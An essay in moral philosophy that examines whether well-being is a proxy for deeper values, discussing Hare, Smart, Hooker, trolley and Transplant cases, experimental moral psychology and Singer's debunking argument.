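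The almanac is a convincing example because sailors agree about what they want to know, and can check the answer when they sight land. Critics of utilitarianism deny that well-being is all we want a moral rule to track, so the comparison relies on a claim they dispute. Smart later accepted that he couldn't prove utilitarianism, and in his part of the book he wrote with Williams, he appealed instead to his readers' benevolence. He thought the duty to keep promises too artificial to be an ultimate principle, but conceded that it is harder to argue against people who add principles of justice and fair distribution to utilitarianism.

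### The archangel and the prole

The Oxford philosopher R. M. Hare thought "rules of thumb" a misleading term for moral principles. An engineer who ignores a rule of thumb feels no guilt, but a decent person who tells a lie does, and Hare was glad of that. His lecture *Moral Conflicts* (1978) describes two levels of moral thinking. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles they learned as children and have strong feelings about. At the critical level, they consider all the facts of a case and ask what they could accept for every case exactly like it, whichever person's position they occupied. Hare argued that anyone who does this properly will reach the same judgement as an act utilitarian.

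To show how the levels fit together, Hare imagined two extreme characters. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses, so he can work out the best act instantly and needs no rules. The prole, named after the lower class in George Orwell's *1984*, can't think critically at all and has to get his principles from other people. Real people resemble both to some degree. Hare held that the right act is the one the archangel would choose, and that good principles are those that bring ordinary people's actions as close as possible to the archangel's.

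Hare compared choosing these principles to deciding whether to wear a seat belt. If belts reduce the risk of injury in 95% of severe collisions and increase it in 5%, it makes sense to wear one, even though we can imagine an unbelted driver being thrown clear of a burning car. Hare thought opponents of utilitarianism make a mistake similar to rejecting seat belts because of the burning car when they describe a sheriff who hangs an innocent man for the general good and knows that nobody will find out. In his view, people recoil because they have learned a principle that works well in common cases, and a utilitarian would want them to have learned it.

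Hare also gave an example in which guilt persists after the person has decided what is right. You are crossing from East to West Berlin with a young woman hidden in your luggage, because the police will mistreat her if they catch her. A guard asks what is in the trunk. You are sure that you ought to lie, and you still feel guilty when you do. Hare said that Jim, who can save nineteen prisoners by shooting one, of course has qualms too, but that they don't show he should refuse.

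The Berlin example gives Hare less support than he needs. It shows that a feeling that something is wrong can outlast the judgement that went with it, since hardly anyone believes that the lie is wrong after a moment's thought. But most people who think calmly about Transplant still believe that the operation is wrong.

Hare's division of labour between everyday principles and critical thinking may also be less stable than he supposed. McDonough (1992), in *Moral Rules, Utilitarianism and Schizophrenic Moral Education*, argues that everyday principles conflict much more often than Hare thought, and that we have no ready-made principle for many decisions. People would then have to think critically very often, which would expose them to the errors the principles were meant to prevent.

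### How sure the agent must be

A simple calculation shows why a utilitarian should usually obey the rule against killing. Suppose that killing one person to save five gains four lives, on balance, if the agent has calculated correctly. If the agent is wrong, it costs a hundred lives, perhaps because the killing becomes known and frightened patients stay away from hospitals. If p is the probability that the calculation is right, killing has the higher expected value only when:

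4p > 100(1 − p)

p > 100/104 ≈ 0.96

| Probability that the agent is right | Expected lives gained by killing |
|---|---|
| 90% | −6.4 |
| 96% | −0.16 |
| 99% | +2.96 |
| 100% | +4 |

The agent therefore needs to be more than about 96% sure, and feeling confident isn't enough. If surgeons who feel 99% sure are right only 90% of the time, each killing causes an average net loss of 6.4 lives. Both Smart and Hare stress that people's calculations tend to favour themselves. Smart's example is an unhappily married man considering divorce. He will probably exaggerate his own misery and underestimate the harm to his children, so he is more likely to reach the correct utilitarian conclusion if he doesn't try to calculate it.

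Philosophers disagree about how large the wider harm would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) describes a society in which everyone knows that others will lie, steal or even assault people whenever they convince themselves it is for the best. D. H. Hodgson, John Hospers and Harsanyi argued that trust would break down in such a society, while Peter Singer and David Lewis argued that it would not.

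If a mistake killed only the patient, the threshold would be 1/(1 + 4), and the surgeon would need to be only 20% sure. So most of the protection this argument gives the patient depends on harm to other people. The threshold also falls as the number of people to be saved rises. If one death could save a thousand people, and a mistake still led to a hundred deaths, the surgeon would need to be only about 9% sure. A utilitarian can reply that someone who claims he can save a thousand people with one body is very likely to be mistaken.

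### What certainty leaves in dispute

Philosophers describe Transplant with p at or very close to 1. The expected gain is then four lives, with no offsetting risk, so an archangel would operate.

By this point the two sides would teach medical students the same rule, and both would worry about a student who felt nothing on breaking it. They can even agree that the patient loses everything and that each of the other five gains as much. They still disagree about why killing him would normally be wrong. For the utilitarian, the reasons are the patient's loss and the risks to others, and in this case the five lives outweigh his loss and the risks are gone. The critic thinks there is a further reason, for example that the patient's body was never the surgeon's to use, and that this reason holds even when the results are certain.

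The stipulated secrecy is a problem for the utilitarian too. Sidgwick accepted that an act can be right in secret when it would be wrong in public, although he knew that common sense rejects this idea. De Lazari-Radek and Singer (2010) defend his view in *Secrecy in consequentialism*.

### Rule-consequentialism

Rule-consequentialists agree with Sidgwick that good consequences explain moral rules, but disagree with Smart about when to break them. They hold that an act is wrong if the rules that have the best consequences forbid it, which makes those rules the criterion of rightness. Act utilitarians also recommend following useful rules, but only as a decision procedure.

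Suppose that over many years surgeons encounter 1,000 cases in which they feel certain that killing one patient would save five, and that they are right in 900 of them. Using the same figures as before, a rule permitting the operation would gain 900 × 4 = 3,600 lives and lose 100 × 100 = 10,000, a net loss of 6,400, so a rule forbidding it is clearly better. The rule-consequentialist concludes that all 1,000 operations would be wrong. The act utilitarian would give surgeons the same rule, but thinks that 900 of the operations would have been right, including the one in Transplant, where the surgeon's prediction is stipulated to be correct.

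In *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), Brad Hooker argued that rule-consequentialism fits our moral convictions better than act utilitarianism does. The best code would probably forbid harming innocent people, stealing and breaking promises, and would require people to give special attention to their families and friends and do some good for others in general. Hooker added a rule that permits breaking the others to prevent a disaster, so a person could break a promise to save a city from burning. In *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale* (2026), Hooker still includes the search for reflective equilibrium among the arguments for the theory.

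An argument by David Lyons, which Smart summarises in Smart and Williams, threatens to remove the difference between rule and act utilitarianism. If breaking the rule "never kill a patient" would have the best results in some special circumstances, then a rule with an exception for those circumstances would be better. If we keep adding useful exceptions, the rule will end up permitting exactly the acts that an act utilitarian would permit. Smart went further. He thought that no list of exceptions could cover every situation that might arise, so the only adequate rule would be to maximise probable benefit, which is just act utilitarianism.

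Lyons's argument works against theories that judge a rule by what would happen if everyone followed it perfectly. Hooker judges a code by what would happen if nearly everyone in each new generation accepted it, and he counts the effort of teaching it and the mistakes people would make. Surgeons who had learned the exception would use it in all 1,000 cases, so adding it would make the code worse.

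This reply depends on human limitations. Archangels could learn any number of exceptions without effort and would never misapply them, so the best code for a hospital staffed by archangels would seem to permit the operation. If the patient would still have a complaint in that hospital, then the difficulty of teaching surgeons exceptions was not why killing him was wrong. Rule-consequentialism matches most people's verdict in the original case, but it can't explain why they would give the same verdict in this one.

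Critics also say that rule-consequentialism is incoherent, because if rules matter only for the good they do, there seems to be no reason to follow one when breaking it would do more good. According to *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism*, Wiland finds the refusal to judge acts directly by the good they do "rather arbitrary". Many philosophers long thought this objection decisive, but Rajczi (2016), in *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Utilitarianism*, says Hooker's reply has made it less secure.

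Hooker replied that a rule-consequentialist need not be committed to maximising the good. She may care instead about acting in ways she can defend impartially, and accept rule-consequentialism because it best fits and explains her moral convictions. She can then keep a promise without contradicting her beliefs, even when breaking it would produce more good overall.

Hooker's reply answers the charge of incoherence, but it weakens the rules-as-proxy hypothesis. In his theory, good consequences explain the rules, but the rules take priority over utility unless disaster threatens, so utility isn't the deeper value. Smart can object that this abandons the best reason for caring about the rules. Hooker can answer that our convictions about particular cases are also evidence, and that Smart's theory fits them badly.

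### Does usefulness explain what the rules say?

Special duties to family and friends seem to conflict with the utilitarian view that everyone counts equally. Sidgwick explained these duties by arguing that affection gives us some of our greatest pleasures, that we know best what the people close to us need, and that they suffer if we fail to give them the help they expect. He also thought that most people can feel strongly about only a few others, and that suppressing those feelings would leave them with what Aristotle called "a watery kindness" towards everyone.

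These are good reasons for a society to encourage friendship, but they don't fully account for what people think friends owe each other. Suppose you have one dose of a painkiller, and your friend and a stranger are in equal pain. Neither of them knows about the drug, and your character and your friendship will be the same whatever you do. Total well-being is therefore the same either way, but most people would say you should give the dose to your friend. If loyalty were purely a proxy for well-being, it shouldn't matter who gets the dose.

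Hare would answer that people are applying a useful principle outside the conditions that make it useful. Utilitarians can give the same answer whenever a rule seems to matter in itself. This makes the hold-fixed test less conclusive for rules than for pain, since no one thinks a toothache seems bad only because of our upbringing.

Rules about fairness raise a similar difficulty. Smart discusses a man who secretly waters his garden during a drought, although the authorities have banned it. His neighbours all obey, so the water he uses makes no difference, and he gives the flowers anonymously to a home for old ladies. Smart thought there were utilitarian considerations on both sides, since the man's secret might make it hard for him to urge others to obey the rule. But a neighbour whose flowers had died would have a simpler objection, that the man had taken an advantage everyone else had given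 up. Usefulness explains why the authorities need the ban, but not why the neighbour has a complaint about a breach that harmed nobody.

The rule against using people is even harder to explain by its usefulness, because it distinguishes between acts with the same outcome. Foot's doctor is allowed to give a scarce drug to five patients instead of one, but not to withhold it from the one so that his organs can save the five. A utilitarian can reply that if doctors were allowed to withhold treatment to obtain organs, they would have a reason to hope some patients died, and patients could never be sure their doctors were trying to cure them.

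That explanation is plausible for hospitals, but the distinction also seems to matter in war. Hare mentions the film *The Cruel Sea*, in which the captain of a warship drops depth charges on an enemy submarine and kills the shipwrecked survivors in the water above it. He is in anguish, and we would think worse of him if he weren't, but many viewers accept his decision. Few would accept it if he had shot the same survivors to lure the submarine to the surface, even though just as many people would die. Fear of doctors can't explain this, so the utilitarian needs another explanation, perhaps that nobody would serve in a navy that used its own sailors as bait.

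### Could the hypothesis accommodate any rule?

Such stories are worryingly easy to find. Sidgwick wrote that he had to show only that each existing rule has some clear tendency to promote happiness, not that it does so better than any other rule would. Almost any rule that a society has kept for long will pass this test. Sidgwick thought a harmful rule might exaggerate a useful feeling, extend it to cases where it doesn't belong, or survive from a time when the rule was useful. He also thought that usefulness explained why people in his day cared more about chastity in women than in men. If they had cared more about chastity in men, a writer using the same method could probably have found a use for that too.

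If a hypothesis would fit any possible moral rule, the rules we have don't support it. Woodard (2019) faces a related problem in *Taking Utilitarianism Seriously*. He develops a more complex utilitarianism, similar in some ways to rule utilitarianism, and hopes it can "match and explain the complexity of our ethical ideas". But the more a philosopher adjusts a theory to fit common morality, the less its fit counts as independent evidence that the rules are proxies for utility.

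The hypothesis can be made strict enough to test. If common rules are proxies for utility, they should be strictest where breaking them does the most harm and relax when circumstances make them less useful, and people should accept exceptions when the usual reasons for a rule don't apply. Some of Sidgwick's examples support these predictions. Islanders who could replace stolen goods with little work were lenient about theft, and lying about a secret ballot strikes many people as harmless. But the view that well-being is one component among several also predicts such cases, so they are better evidence that utility shapes common rules than that it alone does.

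Transplant goes against the last prediction. The usual utilitarian reasons for the rule don't apply, as with the ballot, but this time most people refuse to make an exception. A utilitarian has a good answer, which the 96% threshold supports. Mistaken killings do far more harm than mistaken lies, and nearly everyone who claims to be certain that a killing is for the best is wrong. So a useful rule against killing has to be one that people won't set aside just because someone tells them the results are certain. This explains why people would condemn the operation even if it were right, but they would also condemn it if it were wrong, so their reaction doesn't show which it is.

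## Whether judgements about extreme cases can be trusted

If people would condemn the operation in Transplant whether or not it was wrong, their condemnation is no evidence that it is wrong. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads 70 kilograms for everybody gives no information about anyone's weight. The critics' argument against utilitarianism therefore works only if people's reactions to extreme cases depend at least partly on what is right.

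In *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, Caviola and Greene ask whether the problem lies with utilitarianism or with our intuitions when the two clash. Psychologists can't settle this by experiment alone, but they can find out which factors influence people's judgements, such as the number of people affected, how a death comes about or the order in which people read the cases. We then have to judge which of these factors ought to matter.

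### How people respond to numbers

After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska in 1989, Exxon hired economists to study whether surveys can reliably price such damage. In one experiment, reported in *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues, 1992), they asked people in two shopping malls how much they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil that were killing migrating waterfowl. One group read that the covers would save 2,000 birds, another 20,000 and a third 200,000.

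The economists left out 350 of the 1,205 answers, mostly because people gave no figure or protested against paying. That left about 285 people in each group. Their average offers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group, even though one group would save a hundred times as many birds as another.

Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that the experiment's questionnaire also described the birds as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population, so someone who cared mainly about the population's survival would have seen three small threats. Carson also found that a few very large offers had hidden a real effect. Without the most extreme answers, offers rose by about $8.50 for each percentage point of the population saved, starting from about $47. But on those figures people would still pay only about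 a third more to save 200,000 birds than to save 2,000.

Similar offers across the three groups don't show that people think the number of deaths is unimportant. A shopper with $25 to spare may offer $25 whichever number they see and still agree that 200,000 deaths are far worse. Each group also saw only one number, whereas philosophers usually describe two outcomes side by side.

*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments, with 5,776 participants in all, that come closer to the philosophers' cases. In one of them, 789 Americans chose between two civilisations that differed only in size. Some participants read that everyone in both civilisations was happy, and others that everyone was unhappy. Both groups then faced the same choices for civilisations where life was neither good nor bad. The table gives their average answers on a scale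 from 1 (a strong preference for the smaller civilisation) through 4 (no preference) to 7 (a strong preference for the larger one).

| Life in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

A utilitarian would prefer the larger happy civilisation in every column. The participants agreed when the numbers were small, but on average they preferred a billion happy people to ten billion. The neutral row suggests a reason, because people increasingly favoured the smaller civilisation as the numbers grew even when nobody's life was good or bad. The instructions ruled out overpopulation and gave each civilisation several Earth-like planets, and the researchers dropped participants who said they hadn't accepted this. Several of the rest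 still wrote that they worried about overcrowding.

Subtracting the neutral row roughly corrects for this general dislike of large populations. The preference for more happy people then falls from 0.47 to 0.35 to 0.23, and the preference for fewer unhappy people falls from 1.61 to 1.42 to 1.16. Happiness and misery therefore both seem to have had less influence as the populations grew, although the last column had a million times as many lives at stake as the first.

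Another of these experiments directly tested how people weigh happiness against the number of people. Of its 461 participants, 248 compared unhappy populations. The other 213 compared 1,000 people at the maximum happiness of 100 with a larger but less happy population. On average, they preferred the larger population when it had 100,000 people at 90, but not when it had 100,000 people at 50. Raising the number at 50 to a billion made little difference, even though that population has 500,000 times the total happiness of the original thousand. Someone at 50 has a good life, so the participants were rejecting something much milder than the Repugnant Conclusion.

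Reflection moved the answers somewhat towards the larger population. On the same seven-point scale, where a higher number favours the billion over the thousand, the average rating was 2.91 among people told to answer quickly and 3.55 among people told to think long and hard. Utilitarians can take some encouragement from this, but even the people who reflected leaned towards the thousand.

Many participants may not have understood what a total was. When Caviola and colleagues asked 825 people for the total happiness of 4,000 people at 60 each, or the total unhappiness of 4,000 people at −60 each, only about three in ten gave the right number. More than a third repeated the level of a single person. But the people who answered correctly had much the same preferences as everyone else, so poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation.

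In the most troubling experiment, one civilisation contained 1,000 people at −100, the worst suffering imaginable. The other contained the same people and another 1,000 at −90. On average, participants preferred the second civilisation. Ranking populations by their average gives the same verdict, which philosophers generally treat as a decisive objection to it. Yet when asked in general terms, the same participants said it is bad to add unhappy people even if they are less unhappy than the average. At least one of these judgements must be wrong, and the error can't come from difficulty in picturing billions of people, because the civilisations had only one or two thousand inhabitants.

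### Huemer's explanation of the errors

Huemer thinks four tendencies lead people to underrate a huge population of barely worthwhile lives. They imagine living in each world themselves, which makes the small, happy world more attractive and ignores how many more people get to live in the large one. They react much the same to a million and a billion. They underestimate how much small amounts add up to. And they find it hard to tell a life slightly worth living from one slightly worse than nothing.

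To show how badly people add up small amounts, Huemer imagines folding a huge sheet of paper, a thousandth of an inch thick, in half fifty times. He expects most people to guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick. But each fold doubles the thickness:

2⁵⁰ × 0.001 inches ≈ 1.1 × 10¹² inches ≈ 18 million miles

This shows that people's sense of quantity can fail badly, though the analogy with populations isn't exact. The paper's thickness grows exponentially, whereas a population's total well-being grows in proportion to its size. We can also check the thickness by calculation, but calculation can't show whether total well-being measures how good an outcome is.

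Huemer also appeals to speed limits. If one death is worse than any number of mild headaches, as some people think, it is presumably also worse than any amount of inconvenience. We should then cut speed limits drastically, because that would save at least one life. Hardly anyone supports this. A contractualist can reply that drivers who run a small risk also benefit from faster roads, so the present limits may be justifiable to each of them. We can accept those limits without agreeing that many small conveniences outweigh one death in the way a utilitarian thinks they do.

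When numbers are too large to grasp, we can try shrinking the case. Huemer discusses the view that no amount of mild pleasure is as good as fifty years of ecstasy. He suggests replacing the fifty years with one second, which many people would give up for a thousand years of mild pleasure. If enough mild pleasure can outweigh a second of ecstasy, perhaps enough of it can outweigh fifty years of ecstasy too. But a critic may say that the shorter case leaves out what made the longer one valuable, since fifty years is long enough for a marriage or a life's work.

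Huemer admits that we would expect people to neglect the size of a population whether or not its size matters morally. His explanation therefore weakens the evidence against the Repugnant Conclusion but provides no evidence for it. He supports the conclusion with his argument about three worlds, and with the claim that each step in that argument is more certain than the reaction the argument contradicts.

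His explanation also applies only to some extreme cases. Six patients are easy to picture, and so is the $1,000 that a parent takes from a careless son. Prometheus's Paradox involves vast numbers on both sides, and we are as bad at imagining two hundred million years of torture as we are at imagining trillions of uncomfortable chairs. If we underrate both, it isn't obvious which side our judgement favours.

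### How people respond to harm

Most people agree with Foot that it is right to divert the runaway trolley. In a variant, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path, and most people think pushing the stranger is wrong. Both acts kill one person and save five.

In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and colleagues (2001) used brain scans to look for the source of the difference. They ran two experiments, each with nine participants who responded to sixty dilemmas. When a dilemma involved harming someone up close, participants showed more activity in brain areas associated with emotion and less in areas associated with working memory. People who approved of such harm also took longer to answer, as if they had to overcome a first reaction.

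The evidence from response times was weak. McGuire and colleagues (2009) reanalysed the data and found that the difference in response times came from a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone quickly rejected the proposed act. The difference in moral judgements has held up much better. Bago and colleagues (2022) put trolley cases to 27,502 people in 45 countries and found that people in Western, Eastern and Southern cultures object more when the agent uses physical force on the victim.

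Psychologists often call a person's answer "utilitarian" if they approve of sacrificing one person to save more. Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2015), in *‘Utilitarian’ judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern*, tested whether people who give these answers think like utilitarians. In their first study, 194 Americans considered four dilemmas, including the footbridge. Those who approved of more sacrifices scored higher on a measure of psychopathy (a correlation of 0.29) and were more lenient about business misconduct, such as an executive padding his expenses (a correlation of 0.25). These links are modest, since a correlation of 0.29 means that one variable accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other.

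Genuine utilitarians should also care about distant strangers, so the researchers then asked people how much of an unexpected bonus they would give to a charity for poor countries. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, a later paper from the same group, summarises the results of this and similar tests. People who approved of sacrifices showed no more impartial concern than others, and on some measures less. *Sidetracked by trolleys* adds that approval depends heavily on whether the victim is a compatriot or a foreigner, a relative or a stranger, although such differences shouldn't matter in themselves to a utilitarian.

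Conway and colleagues (2018) replicated many of these results but interpreted them differently. A person may approve of pushing the stranger because she cares about the five, or because she doesn't much mind harming the one. Conway and colleagues used a statistical method to separate these two tendencies, and found that people with stronger antisocial traits were less concerned about causing harm, but not more concerned with saving the greater number. They also found that philosophers who called themselves utilitarians or consequentialists were especially likely to approve of such sacrifices.

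None of this shows whether pushing the stranger is right, since a callous person can give a correct answer for a bad reason. But the experiments suggest that many people who approve of such sacrifices simply feel less of the usual reluctance to harm people. Their agreement is therefore weak support for utilitarianism, even though utilitarians sometimes suggest that such people have seen past a prejudice and thought impartially about everyone's good.

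### Whether philosophers judge better

Years of thinking about cases like these do not seem to make philosophers less prone to bias when they judge them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave trolley cases in different orders to professional philosophers and to other academics. The order has no bearing on whether it is right to divert a trolley, but it changed the philosophers' answers no less than it changed the other academics'.

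The effect was also just as large among philosophers who said they were experts on the issue or had held a stable opinion on it before the experiment. The researchers had some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider other versions of the case, but this made no difference.

These results count against treating philosophers' intuitions as expert testimony, but they don't undermine all intuitions equally. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2012), in *Order effects in moral judgment*, found that order changed people's judgements only about acts they normally consider acceptable. People who had just read about pushing the stranger became less willing to divert the trolley, but those who had just read about diverting it didn't become more willing to push. The judgement that critics of utilitarianism rely on, that pushing is wrong, was therefore the more stable of the two. This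 doesn't show that the judgement is accurate, since prejudices can be stable too.

### Singer's debunking argument

To debunk a judgement is to discount it by showing that it came from a process unlikely to track what matters. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer used Greene's results to debunk the judgement that pushing the stranger is wrong. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People object to pushing the stranger because violence at close range provokes a strong emotional reaction in them.
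2. Humans have this reaction because our ancestors lived in small groups, where people could harm one another only at close range, for example by hitting or pushing.
3. It makes no moral difference whether someone kills at close range or by moving a switch.
4. So the objection to pushing is a response to something morally irrelevant, and we shouldn't count it as evidence against utilitarianism.

Singer thought the judgement in favour of saving five people instead of one was different. Humans did not evolve a special emotional reaction to switches, and the thought that five deaths are worse than one seemed to him more like the result of reasoning.

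Berker replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* (2009) that the argument's force comes entirely from its third premise, which is a moral judgement. No brain scan could show that the distance between killer and victim is morally irrelevant. If we accept that it is irrelevant, we have reason to distrust the objection to pushing without knowing which parts of the brain are active, and if we don't, the scans give us no reason to distrust it.

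Berker also doubted that people are responding to closeness at all. He used a case from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a trolley is heading for five people sitting on a giant turntable. Pushing the turntable would swing them out of danger but crush a bystander. Many people think the push is permissible, even though it is violence at close range. They may object to pushing the stranger because the plan uses his body to stop the trolley, whereas the bystander's body plays no part in saving the five.

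Foot's case of a doctor who withholds a drug to obtain his patient's organs supports Berker's doubt. The doctor uses no physical force, but most people would still be appalled. Singer's argument may explain why the surgeon in Transplant seems especially horrifying, but not why the plan still seems wrong without the violence.

Berker's reply still leaves moral philosophers a use for experiments, because people are often mistaken about what influences them. Someone may believe that she objects only to using people as a means, and then learn that her objection weakens when the agent drops the stranger through a trapdoor by remote control. If she agrees that the method of killing shouldn't matter, the experiment gives her a reason to be less confident in her objection. She needs both the experiment and her moral judgement about the method to reach that conclusion.

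### Whether utilitarian judgements survive the same test

Natural selection has also shaped judgements that utilitarians depend on. Animals that disliked injury and enjoyed food were more likely to survive and reproduce, so we would expect humans to think that pain is bad and pleasure is good whether or not this is true. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a judgement, it also discredits the utilitarian account of what makes outcomes good.

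Kahane (2011) argues in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* that philosophers can't use such arguments only against the judgements they dislike. Evolution has influenced so many of our values that an argument strong enough to discredit the rule against pushing would probably discredit most of our other values too.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer replied in 2012 that evolutionary doubts about moral judgements don't apply to one utilitarian judgement, that a stranger's good matters as much as one's own. Natural selection favours care for oneself, one's relatives and one's allies, but it doesn't obviously favour this belief, so they concluded that people reach it by reasoning.

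This answer protects impartiality, but utilitarians also need the claims that well-being is good and that it can be added up. Most people would say they know pain is bad because they have felt it, and that evolution only gave them the capacity to feel it. But a deontologist can say something similar about killing. She may grant that evolution made her capable of horror at violence, and insist that she has thought calmly about the footbridge case and still finds the killing wrong.

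The participants in the experiments by Caviola and colleagues often didn't add up well-being. A utilitarian can therefore say that her belief in adding isn't a natural prejudice, though that wouldn't show that the belief is true. A critic can use the same results to say that the belief has little support in people's judgements.

### Three complaints about outlandish cases

Philosophers who distrust judgements about extreme cases make at least three objections. They say that we can't imagine the numbers involved, that we rely on ordinary facts which the case rules out, or that we formed our judgements in conditions unlike those in the case. These objections don't all support the same side in the debate over utilitarianism.

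The objection about large numbers mostly helps utilitarians. It gives a reason to doubt people's reactions to the Repugnant Conclusion, and the experiments on happy populations give the objection some support. It doesn't apply to Transplant or any other case involving only a few people.

The complaint about ordinary facts is more useful to a utilitarian explaining away Transplant. Kathleen Wilkes (1988) argued in *Real People* that many imaginary cases mislead us because philosophers change one fact and don't say what else would change with it. Readers of Transplant are told that the surgeon is certain of success and secrecy, but they may not be able to believe it. Suppose a reader keeps a 5% doubt without noticing. On the figures used earlier, the surgeon has to be more than about 96% sure for the operation to be justified on utilitarian grounds, so even a perfect utilitarian with that much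 doubt would condemn it. The participants who worried about overcrowding on several spare planets show that people do assume ordinary facts in cases that exclude them.

A critic can test this explanation by varying the case. If doubts about secrecy produce the judgement, people should be much more willing to accept the operation when the patient's death would look natural and the surgeon is about to retire to a desert island. If they aren't, the explanation becomes less plausible. A critic can also choose cases that leave less room for hidden doubts, such as the realistic case of the parent and the careless son.

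If readers quietly add facts to cases, they also do so in the cases where they agree with utilitarians, so utilitarians can't apply this complaint only to the cases where readers disagree with them. Someone who approves of diverting the trolley may be assuming that the five are passengers and that the one had ignored a warning sign. Her approval would then depend as much on ideas about fault as on the number of lives.

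The objection that we formed our judgements in other conditions applies to utilitarians as well as their critics. Nobody has had to choose between populations of ten billion and a hundred trillion, so neither experience nor upbringing has prepared us to judge such a choice. This makes the reaction against the Repugnant Conclusion less credible. But people who accept utilitarianism because it fits their judgements in ordinary cases have no more experience of such populations than its critics do. A formula fitted to men of ordinary height can be badly wrong about Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record, and our lack of good intuitions about men that tall doesn't make the formula more accurate.

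Some philosophers add that moral principles exist to guide people in this world, so it doesn't matter what they imply elsewhere. In *How Outlandish Can Imaginary Cases Be?*, Jakob Elster (2011) distinguishes this objection from the objection that our intuitions about strange worlds are unreliable. A utilitarian can accept the first objection if she is offering a decision procedure, but not if she is offering a criterion of rightness for every possible choice, because she is then making a claim about those worlds herself.

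A utilitarian can reply that her theory doesn't rest on ordinary cases. Sidgwick thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one person's good matters no more than another's. If we can see that this is true just by understanding it, it should hold as securely for a hundred trillion people as for two.

Even if we grant Sidgwick this principle, it doesn't determine how to combine different people's goods. Nebel's ranking scores important and trivial goods separately, and within each score, everyone's goods count equally. It still implies that no number of lives of muzak and potatoes is better than ten billion excellent ones. To reject that ranking, a utilitarian needs a further reason to believe that enough small goods can outweigh any large one.

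Huemer's argument supplies such a reason, using numbers small enough to picture. It starts with one person at a welfare level of 100. The first step raises her to 101 and adds 99 people at 1, and the second puts all hundred people at 3. If both steps are improvements, a hundred people at 3 are better than one person at 100. But to reach the Repugnant Conclusion, a reader has to assume that the same steps are still improvements when there are a hundred trillion people and each life is barely worth living. She has no more experience of that world than the critic who recoils from it.

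## Whether the proxy argument concedes what it attacks

Even if people's judgements about extreme cases are reliable, utilitarians have another reply to the proxy argument. A critic who calls well-being a proxy is saying that it serves some deeper value imperfectly, which sounds like a complaint about results. A utilitarian can therefore say that the critic already accepts the most important part of utilitarianism.

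The critic is variously said to have accepted that outcomes decide what is right, that well-being is the standard for judging outcomes, or that enough well-being outweighs everything else.

### Changing the list of goods

One version of the charge concerns the critic's deeper values:

1. If well-being is a proxy, it matters only because of some deeper value, such as fairness or knowledge.
2. If something is valuable, the right act is the one that brings about as much of it as possible.
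3. So the right act is the one that brings about as much of the deeper value as possible.
4. So the critic is a consequentialist who disagrees with utilitarians only about what makes outcomes good.

Some critics, such as Moore, can accept this without difficulty. As Parfit pointed out in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), a consequentialist can value equality, and so prefer a smaller total of benefits if people share it more equally. She can think that deception, coercion and betrayal are bad in themselves. She can also care about the past, and say that the world goes better if a stolen bicycle is returned to its owner, even if the thief would get just as much pleasure from it.

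Parfit stressed that a theory containing all these principles is "very different from Utilitarianism". So even when the charge is accurate, it doesn't rescue utilitarianism.

The concession creates a problem for the critic, as seen in the version of Transplant where someone has tried to murder the five patients. If killings are simply bad things to minimise, the surgeon should still operate.

Critics who can't accept that verdict will deny premise 2 and say that some values call for respect as well as promotion, or instead of it. Someone who promotes promise-keeping tries to ensure that people break as few promises as possible, while someone who respects it keeps her own. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing*, Abe can prevent Bert and Carl from breaking their promises only by breaking one of his own. If all that matters is promoting promise-keeping,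 Abe should break his promise, since one broken promise is better than two, but according to common sense he should keep it.

Parfit put the difference in terms of aims. Consequentialists give everyone the same aims, such as reducing coercion overall, while many other views give each person a separate aim, such as not coercing anyone himself. Several of the proposed deeper values are of the second kind. For example, Foot's driver must not run over the person in the way, even if doing so would prevent two other drivers from running people over.

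Many consequentialists find this puzzling, because anyone who thinks killing is terrible should presumably want fewer killings. Scheffler (1985), replying to Foot, explained that such restrictions seem paradoxical because they appear to forbid people from producing the best state of affairs they can. A critic can answer that the surgeon owes it to his patient not to kill him, and that the danger to other people doesn't cancel this duty, because its purpose was never to keep the number of killings down.

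### Turning a rule into a ranking

Consequentialists can try to accommodate this answer by consequentialising it, which means restating a rival theory as a consequentialist one. In *Consequentializing moral theories*, Portmore (2007) does this by taking whatever the rival theory treats as relevant to whether an act is right and making it relevant to how outcomes rank. If the theory forbids breaking promises, for example, the consequentialist ranks an outcome lower because it contains a broken promise. Portmore argues that this works for every plausible theory.

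Suppose Boris is about to kill two people, and Anna can stop him only by killing someone else. The rule "do not kill, even to prevent two killings" forbids her to kill that person.

Suppose everyone shares a single ranking, in which each killing counts as −10, whoever commits it. The outcome is worth −10 if Anna kills and −20 if she doesn't, so she should kill. A heavier penalty doesn't change this, because if each killing counts as −1,000, the outcomes are worth −1,000 and −2,000.

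The consequentialist therefore has to let the ranking of outcomes differ from person to person. For example, each person might count a killing they commit as three times as bad as a killing by anyone else.

| Whose ranking | Anna kills one | Boris kills two | Which outcome ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's | −30 | −20 | Boris kills two |
| Boris's | −10 | −60 | Anna kills one |
| A bystander's | −10 | −20 | Anna kills one |

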